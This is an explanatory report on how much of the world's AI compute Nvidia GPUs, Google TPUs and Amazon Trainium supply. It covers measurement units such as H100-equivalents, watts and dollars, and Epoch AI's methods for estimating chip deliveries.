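# Market shares of AI compute across Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium, and what they imply for frontier labs

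## The three chip families, and who designs, owns and uses them

Three families of chips provide most of the world's computing power for artificial intelligence (AI): Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies. Google and Amazon developed theirs for their own data centres, where they use the chips or rent them out. None of the three companies regularly publishes how many chips it delivers, so outsiders estimate market shares from revenue, prices, electricity and occasional remarks by executives. The shares matter most to the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they affect which suppliers those companies depend on and how much they pay for computing power.

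### Accelerators, training and inference

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, consists largely of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer of the network, where it repeats the process. A large model needs many billions of these multiplications for every word it writes. Most of them do not depend on each other's results, so a chip that performs thousands at the same time finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Chips built for this arithmetic are called accelerators. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs because the company began with chips for computer graphics, which requires similar arithmetic. People loosely call any accelerator a GPU.

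Accelerators are used for training and inference. In training, a developer repeatedly runs the model on many examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In inference, the model runs with its weights fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both require many chips. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Schultz writes in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, Amazon's own account of its chip business, that a leading model needs up to hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

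All three chip families handle both training and inference. Despite its name, Trainium runs most of the inference on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells access to AI models. The division between training and inference also differs from the division between developing a model and selling it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that the run that produces a named model comes after a long series of experiments, which also use a good deal of computing power.

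Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, the five with the most computing power, or compute, in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). The largest owners of chips are the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta have in-house frontier labs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies.

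### How each family gets made and sold

Nvidia designs GPUs and sells them to any company that American export rules allow. GPUs have to be installed in servers, and many reach customers through firms such as Dell and Supermicro, which build and sell those servers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that H100 servers packaged by Nvidia itself brought in only about a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue. Drawing on Nvidia's earnings commentary and analysts' estimates, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers accounted for around half of the revenue from Nvidia's main AI chips in 2023–2025. The rest came from buyers such as smaller cloud companies, xAI and Chinese firms, which for a time could buy versions that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the export rules.

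Google and Amazon are also large Nvidia customers. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), about a quarter of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 came from Nvidia chips. A company's share of the world's compute therefore differs from the share provided by the chip family it designs.

Google designs the TPU's architecture, which sets what the chip computes and how its main parts fit together. Broadcom, an American chip designer, turns that plan into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates them. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom at a price that includes Broadcom's profit margin, so Broadcom's accounts are one of the better sources for estimating how many TPUs exist. The arrangement looks likely to last. Broadcom disclosed an agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs,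 and another to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks through as late as 2031, in a filing quoted in Converge Digest's *Broadcom secures long-term role in Google's TPU roadmap*.

Amazon keeps more of the work inside the company. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, and Annapurna's engineers now develop Trainium from the chip through to the finished server. Two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, help, though Epoch AI notes reports that they earn much less from this work than Broadcom earns from the TPU. TSMC also fabricates Trainium. Amazon manages its own supply chain and buys components from several vendors at once. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, connects this practice with Amazon's aim of getting systems running quickly at the lowest total cost. Customers rent Trainium through Amazon Web Services (AWS),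 Amazon's cloud business.

These different routes all draw on the same scarce factory capacity, so one designer can run short because the others have ordered more. A separate Epoch AI dataset tracks how much of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each use. It covers processors, high-speed memory and CoWoS, the TSMC process that packages the two together.

The rest of the market consists of AMD's Instinct GPUs (the most direct competitors to Nvidia's), Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and custom designs such as Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. OpenAI also has a custom chip, which Broadcom began shipping in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Epoch AI thinks that chips outside the three main families, excluding those from AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, probably make up less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

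### One chip from designer to user

The seventh-generation TPU went into production in the second half of 2025. Google's engineers design the architecture, Broadcom lays out the circuits and orders the chip, and TSMC fabricates it and packages it with its memory. Broadcom then delivers the chip to Google and records the sale. The chip enters the statistics at this point because outsiders can see the sale.

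A delivered chip cannot compute anything until workers fit it into a server and a rack, connect it to thousands of others and supply it with power and cooling. How long this takes is not well documented. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, said in May 2025 that a machine started earning income about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Installation can also take longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's then-new GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them.

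Google can give its TPUs to Google DeepMind for work on the Gemini models, use them for search or for choosing advertisements, or rent them to Google Cloud customers. Anthropic, one of the larger customers, can use the TPUs it rents to train its next model or to answer questions that people send to Claude through Anthropic's own app or Google's cloud platform. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best (Anthropic, 2026).

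### Four meanings of market share

"Google's share of AI chips" could refer to any of several stages on this path, four of which are shown in the table. The world totals come from Epoch AI and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They are in H100-equivalents (H100e), which count each chip as a multiple or fraction of one Nvidia H100.

| Share of | What goes into the total | World total | Where a TPU that Anthropic rents appears |
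|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Chips delivered in a given period | Over 10 million H100e in 2025 | Under TPUs, in the quarter of delivery |
| Installed stock | Everything delivered so far | About 20 million H100e at end-2025 | Under TPUs by family, under Google by owner |
| Operational compute | The part of the stock already running | About 12–16 million H100e at end-2025 | As for the stock, but only once it is switched on |
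| Use by a lab | Compute available to one lab, rented or owned | Five frontier labs together: probably under half of operational compute | Under Anthropic |

Shipments change fastest. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom delivered roughly 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to about 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this was double the computing power delivered in the previous quarter, partly because the newer chips are more powerful. A chip family's share of shipments in one such quarter is a good indication of where the family is heading, but only a weak one of what is already in data centres.

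A chip family's share of the installed stock changes more slowly than its share of shipments, because the stock includes earlier years' deliveries. Suppose a family has 10% of a stock of 10 million H100e, and the next year it supplies 30% of another 10 million. It then has 4 million of 20 million, or 20% of the stock. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible, since deliveries in 2025 made up half or more of all the AI compute that existed at the end of that year.

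Operational compute is smaller than the total stock because chips take time to install. Since fleets grow at different rates, this delay affects shares as well as totals. Epoch AI assumes a wait of between half a quarter and two quarters for both Google and Meta, and estimates that about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, compared with 74% of Meta's. Google's stock had grown faster, so more of it was new and not yet installed. The estimates are highly uncertain, with a range of 55% to 88% for Google. A fast-growing chip family will likewise tend to have a slightly smaller share of operational compute than of deliveries.

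Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, while Epoch's figures on use assign the same chips to the company renting them. A TPU that Anthropic rents therefore counts toward Google in ownership, but toward Anthropic rather than Google DeepMind in use.

Whether we count the chips a company owns or the chips it can use affects who appears to be ahead. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world's stock and more than any other company, while OpenAI owned almost none. But by Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million. The range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so nobody outside the two companies can tell which lab had more available.

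Ownership and use are not always clear-cut. Joint ventures and outside investors hold part of some data centres, and the rule that Google owns the TPUs is starting to have exceptions. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes a deal in which lenders put up roughly $35 billion to buy TPU systems for Anthropic to lease.

Use is harder to assign when a cloud company runs a lab's model for the cloud company's own customers. Epoch AI assigns these chips based on who pays for them and who books the revenue. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts those chips, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft served OpenAI's models and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's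 total. Counting them could raise OpenAI's figure by as much as a quarter.

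## Choosing a unit: chips, computing power, watts or dollars

Market share also depends on the unit of measurement. Analysts count AI hardware in chips, computing power, watts or dollars, and the same hardware can make up half of the total in one unit and a tenth in another.

A chip count is the simplest of the four units. It works well for a single chip model, since twice as many H100s can do twice as much arithmetic, but it can mislead badly when it combines different models. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* lists Trainium2's 8-bit speed as nearly seven times that of the first Trainium, so two fleets with the same total of Trainium chips could have very different computing power.

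Even the word "chip" can mean different things. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" combines two GPUs with a CPU, so a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips and 72 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database warns that industry reports of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Google's programming tools list each seventh-generation TPU (TPU v7, or Ironwood) as two devices.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

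A number of chips converts into H100-equivalents as follows:

H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

An H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, where "8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speeds because AI companies now widely run models in 8-bit formats, and the major labs also train in them.

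Manufacturers state peak speeds in different ways. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some of the weights because they are zero. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, and the "dense" speed without it is half as high. Nvidia lists a GB200 rack at 720,000 trillion operations per second, or 10,000 trillion for each of its 72 GPUs. Halving that gives 5,000 trillion, which matches SemiAnalysis's dense figure. AWS already states the Trainium2's speed as dense, so comparing it with Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 would value a Trainium2 at a third of an H100 instead of two-thirds.

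The table gives the resulting factors. Its last two columns show how fast each chip reads its memory, which matters for inference.

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | 5,000 | 2.53 | 8.0 | 2.39 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 | 0.93 | 1.64 | 0.49 |
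| TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 7.38 | 2.20 |
| Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 0.87 |

The factor for the TPU v6e, the generation before the v7, depends on the number format. Eight-bit numbers can be integers (INT8) or floating-point numbers (FP8), which cover a wider range of values and suit training better. Epoch AI uses whichever speed is higher. Google Cloud lists the v6e at 1,836 trillion operations per second in INT8, but Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives it 918 trillion in FP8, because the v7 was the first TPU to support that format. A v6e is therefore worth 0.93 of an H100 for work in INT8 and 0.46 for training in FP8. Nvidia's GB300, the successor to the GB200, is instead faster in FP8. Nvidia lists a GB300 rack at 720,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 24,000 trillion in INT8.

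### The same chips in four units

Amazon disclosed in early 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Multiplying by 1,299/1,979 converts them to about 0.92 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that each chip needs 871 watts, including its share of the servers and network, or about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) in all. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of roughly $4,000 per chip. At that price, Amazon paid about $5.6 billion.

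Now suppose that someone installs 1.4 million GB200 GPUs next to them, at 2,090 watts and $33,000 to $42,000 each.

| Unit | 1.4 million Trainium2 | 1.4 million GB200 GPUs | Trainium2's share of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 50% |
| Computing power | 0.92 million H100e | 3.54 million H100e | 21% |
| Power for computing equipment | 1.2 GW | 2.9 GW | 29% |
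| Purchase cost of the chips | $5.6 billion | $46–59 billion | 9–11% |

All four shares describe the same hardware. Trainium2's share is larger in watts than in H100e because the chip needs more electricity for each unit of computing power.

### What a gigawatt includes

Power figures can refer to the chip, the server, all the computing equipment or the whole site. A GB200 GPU has a thermal design power of about 1,200 watts, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. The processors and connections inside the server bring the figure to about 1,830 watts per GPU. Switches between servers and other shared equipment add another 14%, bringing the total for all the computing equipment, called the IT power, to 2,090 watts. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

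Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at full load for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. At 1.4, a GB200 accounts for about 2,900 watts of facility power, and the GPU itself draws about 40% of that.

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips could therefore appear in three reports as about 0.7, 1.2 or 1.5 GW. The first figure covers only the chips, as in Epoch AI's sales data, the second is IT power, and the third is facility power. All three are rough because Amazon has not published the power needs of its Trainium2 servers. Epoch AI applies the overheads of Nvidia's GB200 rack to other companies' servers. Google does not publish the TPU v7's power either. The chip-analysis site XPU.pub infers about 1,000 watts per chip from Google's statement that 9,216 of them need nearly 10 megawatts (MW).

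The difference matters when a lab announces its capacity in gigawatts without saying which kind of power it means. OpenAI said that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this means IT power, partly because under the other reading OpenAI would have just over 1 million H100e, which would be surprisingly low, instead of about 1.7 million. Sites also normally consume less than their capacity. Epoch AI puts the average at 60–80%, because of idle time and maintenance.

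Converting a power figure to H100e starts with IT power, which is facility power divided by PUE. Dividing IT power by the IT power per chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the chip's H100e factor gives the total in H100e. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 690,000 H100s, or 0.69 million H100e. The same gigawatt can run 1.15 million Trainium2 chips (0.75 million H100e) or 480,000 GB200s (1.2 million H100e).

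Converting watts to computing power depends heavily on which chips are in the building. If the chips are undisclosed, Epoch AI bases its estimate on what the owner was buying about three months earlier. The conversion also changes as owners install newer chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Nebraska site with 237 MW of IT power holds 199,000 H100e. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028, two-thirds more power and four and a half times the compute.

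Despite these complications, power has the great advantage that outsiders can see signs of it. Data centres need permits for their backup generators, and satellite photographs show most cooling equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity from the size of the fans. The result almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside.

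### What a price includes

Dollars are the natural unit for comparing chips with a lab's budget, and Nvidia and Broadcom publish their revenue every quarter. But chip prices measure different things in each family. An Nvidia GPU's price includes Nvidia's profit, while a TPU's is what Google pays Broadcom and a Trainium2's is the cost to Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU inside a GB200, costs about $6,400 to make. At that cost, the 1.4 million GPUs in the example would come to about $9 billion instead of $46–59 billion. Nvidia's share of spending on chips therefore overstates its share of computing power.

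The price of a chip can also depend on the buyer. Epoch AI plans to adjust the TPU prices it uses as outside companies such as Anthropic begin to buy TPUs directly. If those companies pay more than Google does, the TPU's share in dollars will rise even if TPU deliveries don't increase.

Chip prices don't cover the full cost of a data centre. For every type of hardware, Epoch AI uses an average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. At $26 billion per gigawatt, the servers and networks for Amazon's Trainium2 chips would cost about $32 billion, more than five times the estimated cost of the chips in them. The average probably fits Nvidia's hardware much better than Amazon's.

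### Where peak speed misleads

H100e measures what a chip could do if its arithmetic units were always busy. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. During training, a chip can read a weight from memory once and use it on many examples, so the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

Inference is different because a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. For a model with 40 billion weights of one byte each, a single H100 takes about 12 milliseconds to read the weights. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition per weight, takes about 0.04 milliseconds at peak speed. With one user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

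Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. In this example, keeping the arithmetic units busy would take roughly 300 simultaneous users. But each conversation also takes up memory, which the chip has to read too. Inference speed therefore often depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast the chip can read it.

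Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips match about 1.2 million H100s in memory bandwidth, compared with 0.92 million in peak operations per second. A TPU v6e matches nearly a full H100 in peak operations per second but only about half of one in memory bandwidth. A v6e therefore counts for more than a Trainium2 in H100e but for much less in bandwidth.

Google's eighth-generation TPUs show that chip designers will give up peak speed for better memory. According to Tom's Hardware, the TPU 8i, built for inference, has 20% lower peak speed than the TPU 8t, built for training, but about a third more memory and bandwidth. The TPU 8i would nonetheless rate lower in H100e. Nvidia's GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, but both chips have the same 8-bit speed and therefore the same H100e.

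Connections between chips also matter. Large models often have to be spread over dozens of chips, and SemiAnalysis attributes the GB200 rack's strength in serving these models to the fast network inside the rack.

Measured inference performance can differ widely from what peak figures suggest. Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 in which a B200 produced a million tokens for about $0.02, compared with $0.09 on an H100. The H100's cost per token was thus about 4.5 times the B200's, even though the B200 is the more expensive chip and its peak 8-bit speed is at most about 2.5 times the H100's. The tests did not isolate the effect of the hardware, because the B200 ran Nvidia's own inference software while the H100 ran the open-source program vLLM, and the B200 delivered tokens to each user slightly more slowly.

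The choice of number format used to make little difference, but it matters more for newer chips. A Trainium2 is worth 0.67 of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, almost the same as with 8-bit numbers (FP8). According to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Trainium3 is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 in FP8 but almost no faster in 16-bit arithmetic. Compared with Nvidia's B300, the GPU inside a GB300, Trainium3 is half as fast in FP8 but only a sixth as fast with 4-bit numbers, which some operators use for inference. The more inference moves to 4-bit numbers, the more H100e will understate Nvidia's share of inference computing power.

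Chips also run below their peak speed because they lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The fraction of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation, and comparing families in H100e assumes that they all have the same utilisation. If GB200s instead reached 40% of their peak and Trainium2 chips only 30%, Trainium2's share of the computing power in the example would fall from 21% to 16%. These utilisation figures are invented, because developers seldom publish the real ones.

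Better software can make installed chips more productive without increasing their H100e count. SemiAnalysis blamed bugs and slow networking for the first Trainium's poor record in training generative models, and Amazon used the chip for simpler work such as detecting credit-card fraud, as well as for inference. Google Cloud lists models that it has tuned for the TPU v7 and that customers can run without changing their code. A customer with a different model may have to do some of the tuning first.

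### Matching the unit to the question

H100e is the best unit for estimating how much of the world's AI compute each chip family provides, because it accounts for differences between generations and is a fair guide to training capacity. Chip counts are better for tracking quarterly deliveries of one chip model, or for checking a company's announcement against its suppliers' revenue.

Watts show whether a company has the electricity and buildings to run the chips it has ordered. Labs often describe their capacity in watts, so an outsider may have no other starting point. Dollars are the right unit for working out who profits from the chips and how much money a lab must raise.

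None of the four units is a good measure of how many users a fleet can serve. Memory bandwidth is a better rough guide. Measured token output is better still, but the available benchmarks test particular models and software rather than a whole company's fleet.

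## Estimating how many chips each company has delivered

Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of deliveries for all three chip families, along with its assumptions and much of its code. Its method differs for each family because the companies disclose different things. For Nvidia, it divides the company's reported AI hardware revenue by GPU prices. Google reports nothing comparable for TPUs, but its supplier Broadcom reports revenue from AI chips. Amazon has no Trainium sales figure to publish, so that estimate relies on a single disclosure and on what outsiders can learn about the data centers that house the chips.

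All three procedures estimate shipments, not operational compute.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into compute and networking. Networking covers the cables and switches that connect chips, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Compute has made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue in recent years and comes almost entirely from hardware. Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion.

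Nvidia's compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later, and was $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Because revenue grew so fast, errors about the newest GPUs matter far more than errors about old ones.

The next step is to divide each quarter's revenue among GPU models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives reveal a lot about it on earnings calls. For instance, they said that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. Most of the rest came from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more memory) and the H20 (a much weaker version for China).

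Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by an average price. This price should be the compute revenue that Nvidia earns per GPU, which is less than a customer pays for a working system. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. Part of that money counts as networking revenue, and part goes to other companies that supply components or assemble the rack. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025, and subtracting 18% leaves about $36,000–40,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimates a lower rack price of $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU before any deduction. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000–42,000 and calls its width "somewhat unprincipled".

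Prices are better documented for older GPUs. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the price of an H100 or H200 falls from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. Its middle estimate for an H20 in 2025 is $11,400.

For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter from February to April 2025. That was about 13% of its compute revenue, which implies a total of roughly $35 billion.

| GPU | Share of compute revenue | Revenue | Average price | GPUs delivered |
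|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 70% | $24.5 billion | $37,000 | 660,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 17% | $6.0 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 |
| H20 | 13% | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 |

The H20 brought in an eighth of the revenue but made up nearly a third of the GPUs, so dividing the whole $35 billion by the price of a Blackwell GPU would give 950,000 GPUs instead of 1.3 million.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October, so Epoch AI redistributes the results to fit calendar quarters, assuming that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. When sales are growing, this counts some chips slightly too early, but it doesn't change the cumulative total.

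### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many GPUs the company had shipped through October, excluding China. Outsiders can rarely check their estimates so directly.

| Generation | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |

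Huang's slide gave a figure of 6 million for Blackwell, but Nvidia had started to count each die (piece of silicon) as a GPU, and each Blackwell GPU contains two. A reader who missed the small print would have doubled the count.

Rounding can't easily explain the Blackwell gap. The model's 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5 million dies, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round down than up.

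Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. That would explain why it counted too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells, but it would account for less than half of the Blackwell shortfall. The 300,000 extra Hoppers are worth around $8 billion at the model's prices, enough to buy a little over 200,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwell GPUs.

Prices could account for the rest. Blackwell GPUs cost about $39,000 on average in the model. At about $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the GB200, the same revenue would correspond to 3 million GPUs. The average could be that low if many customers bought cheaper versions. The model prices every Blackwell GPU as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but B200s and B300s sold outside those systems cost slightly less, and the weaker B100 costs even less. The model's split between the GB200 and the more expensive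 GB300 could also be wrong.

Huang also put Hopper sales outside China at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, but Epoch AI's own allocation gives about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean 5 million GPUs, which is too many to round to 4 million. Epoch AI therefore thinks Nvidia's revenue per GPU was closer to $30,000, perhaps because some of the money came from sales of complete servers.

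The good match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI consulted Nvidia's disclosure when it chose its prices. According to its changelog, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that a bug had made the code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to its original value. Epoch AI describes no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% error there is probably a fairer measure of how well the method works without a disclosure to guide it.

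Nvidia's disclosed totals come to about 11.6 million H100 equivalents, and the modelled totals come to about 10.7 million. This 7% difference has a modest effect on the market shares.

### TPUs: following the money through Broadcom

Broadcom's AI chip revenue includes networking chips as well as the custom accelerators it makes for several customers. Estimating the number of TPUs from that figure takes three steps.

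Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said custom accelerators made up 65% of the total in the third quarter. Epoch AI assumes the share was similar for the whole year, which gives about $13 billion of custom accelerator revenue.

Google's part of the $13 billion is harder to establish. Its part for 2024 could be estimated because Meta had to disclose its spending with Broadcom, whose chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Meta spent about $987 million that year. Google and Meta were then Broadcom's two main customers for custom accelerators, so subtracting Meta's spending from the $8–8.5 billion that Broadcom earned from these chips leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

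For 2025, Epoch AI uses a share of about 90%, or roughly $12 billion. It checks this figure in two ways, though neither is very strong. Google's capital spending grew by about 75% in 2025, and TPU spending reached $12–13 billion if it grew at the same rate, but Google could have shifted its spending between chips and buildings. Other analysts estimate $11–13 billion, but they work from much the same evidence.

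The last step is to divide by price. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin.

| TPU | Estimated price to Google | Range | Main production period in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | $2,000–3,500 | Mid-2023 to late 2024 |
| v5p | $6,000 | $5,000–7,600 | Early 2024 to late 2025 |
| v6e | $4,100 | $3,400–5,000 | Late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 |
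| v7 | $12,000 | $9,800–14,700 | From the second half of 2025 |

TPU prices vary so much that the count depends on which versions Google was buying, and neither Google nor Broadcom reports that. Epoch AI estimates the mix from launch dates and conversations with industry experts. It understands that TPU production lines switch quickly from one chip to its successor, whereas Nvidia sells two generations side by side for several quarters. Production of cheaper inference chips does overlap with production of larger training chips, as it did with the v6e and v5p for much of 2025.

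If Broadcom earned $3 billion from TPUs in one quarter, and 80% of the chips were v6e and 20% v5p, the average price would be 0.8 × $4,100 + 0.2 × $6,000 = $4,480. Broadcom would then have delivered about 670,000 chips that quarter. The mix is invented, but $3 billion is about right for a quarter in 2025.

To see how much the mix matters, imagine that Google had spent the full $12 billion on a single model.

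| Everything spent on | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

The same budget buys almost three times as many v6e chips as v7s, but only about 17% more computing power. A v7 costs nearly three times as much as a v6e and is two and a half times as fast, so computing power costs about $4,400 per H100e with the v6e and $5,100 with the v7. Someone who knows Google's spending can therefore make a decent estimate of its total compute without knowing which of the two chips it bought.

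This works only if the chips offer similar value, and older TPUs don't. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its production mix after experts told it that newer generations had replaced older ones faster than it had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their cost by 3%, but their computing power by 36%, mainly because it put Google's switch to advanced chips such as the v6e at an earlier date. The result also depends on counting the v6e at its INT8 speed. Measured in FP8, the 2.9 million v6e chips would equal only about 1.4 million H100e.

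An error in price can distort the estimate more than an error in the mix. One research firm put the price of the v7 at $8,000, compared with Epoch AI's $12,000. At the lower price, $12 billion would buy 1.5 million v7 chips, or 3.5 million H100e, 50% more than in the table. Two other estimates, of $12,000 and $13,000, support Epoch AI's figure, and the research firm's prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e agree closely with Epoch AI's.

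Google has never published a total to check this against. The closest substitute is a figure of about 2.4 million TPUs shipped in 2025, from 龙's article *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Dividing $12 billion by 2.4 million gives an average price of $5,000, which is plausible for a year in which Google bought mostly v6e chips, some v5p and the first v7s.

### Trainium: counting from buildings and from a disclosure

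Epoch AI has counted Trainium2 chips in two ways, and the answers were far apart.

Epoch AI's first method started from data centres. Amazon has built two large sites for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, as part of what it calls Project Rainier. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that the sites together held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To calculate a worldwide total from this, it had to estimate what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic was using.

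| Input | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Trainium2 at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | – | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | – | 60–90% |
| All Trainium2 | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

The range for the sites' share comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of the building work, was about 15% of its year-end capacity. Epoch AI calls the range for Anthropic's share a rough guess. It had evidence that Anthropic used more Trainium2 than anyone else, but little evidence on whether Anthropic's share was 60% or 90%.

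The 1.9 million figure comes from Epoch AI's current version of this calculation. Its original estimate, made in early January 2026 from the same kind of evidence, was 2.5 million.

On 5 February, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate, which had been 1.8 times too high, to match Amazon's figure.

Amazon's disclosure needs some interpretation. Its executives said on the earnings call that "over 1.4 million" chips had "landed". That number is a minimum, though they would presumably have said 1.5 million if they could. "Landed" might mean delivered or already running. If it means running, the figure undercounts deliveries. The figure also seems to describe early February, so it would overstate deliveries through the end of December. These errors would partly offset each other, and Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its estimate for the end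 of 2025, with a suggested margin of perhaps 10%.

An older forecast supports the lower number. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used Amazon's bookings of TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI thinks that Amazon received about 300,000 in 2024, which brings the total to 1.4 million.

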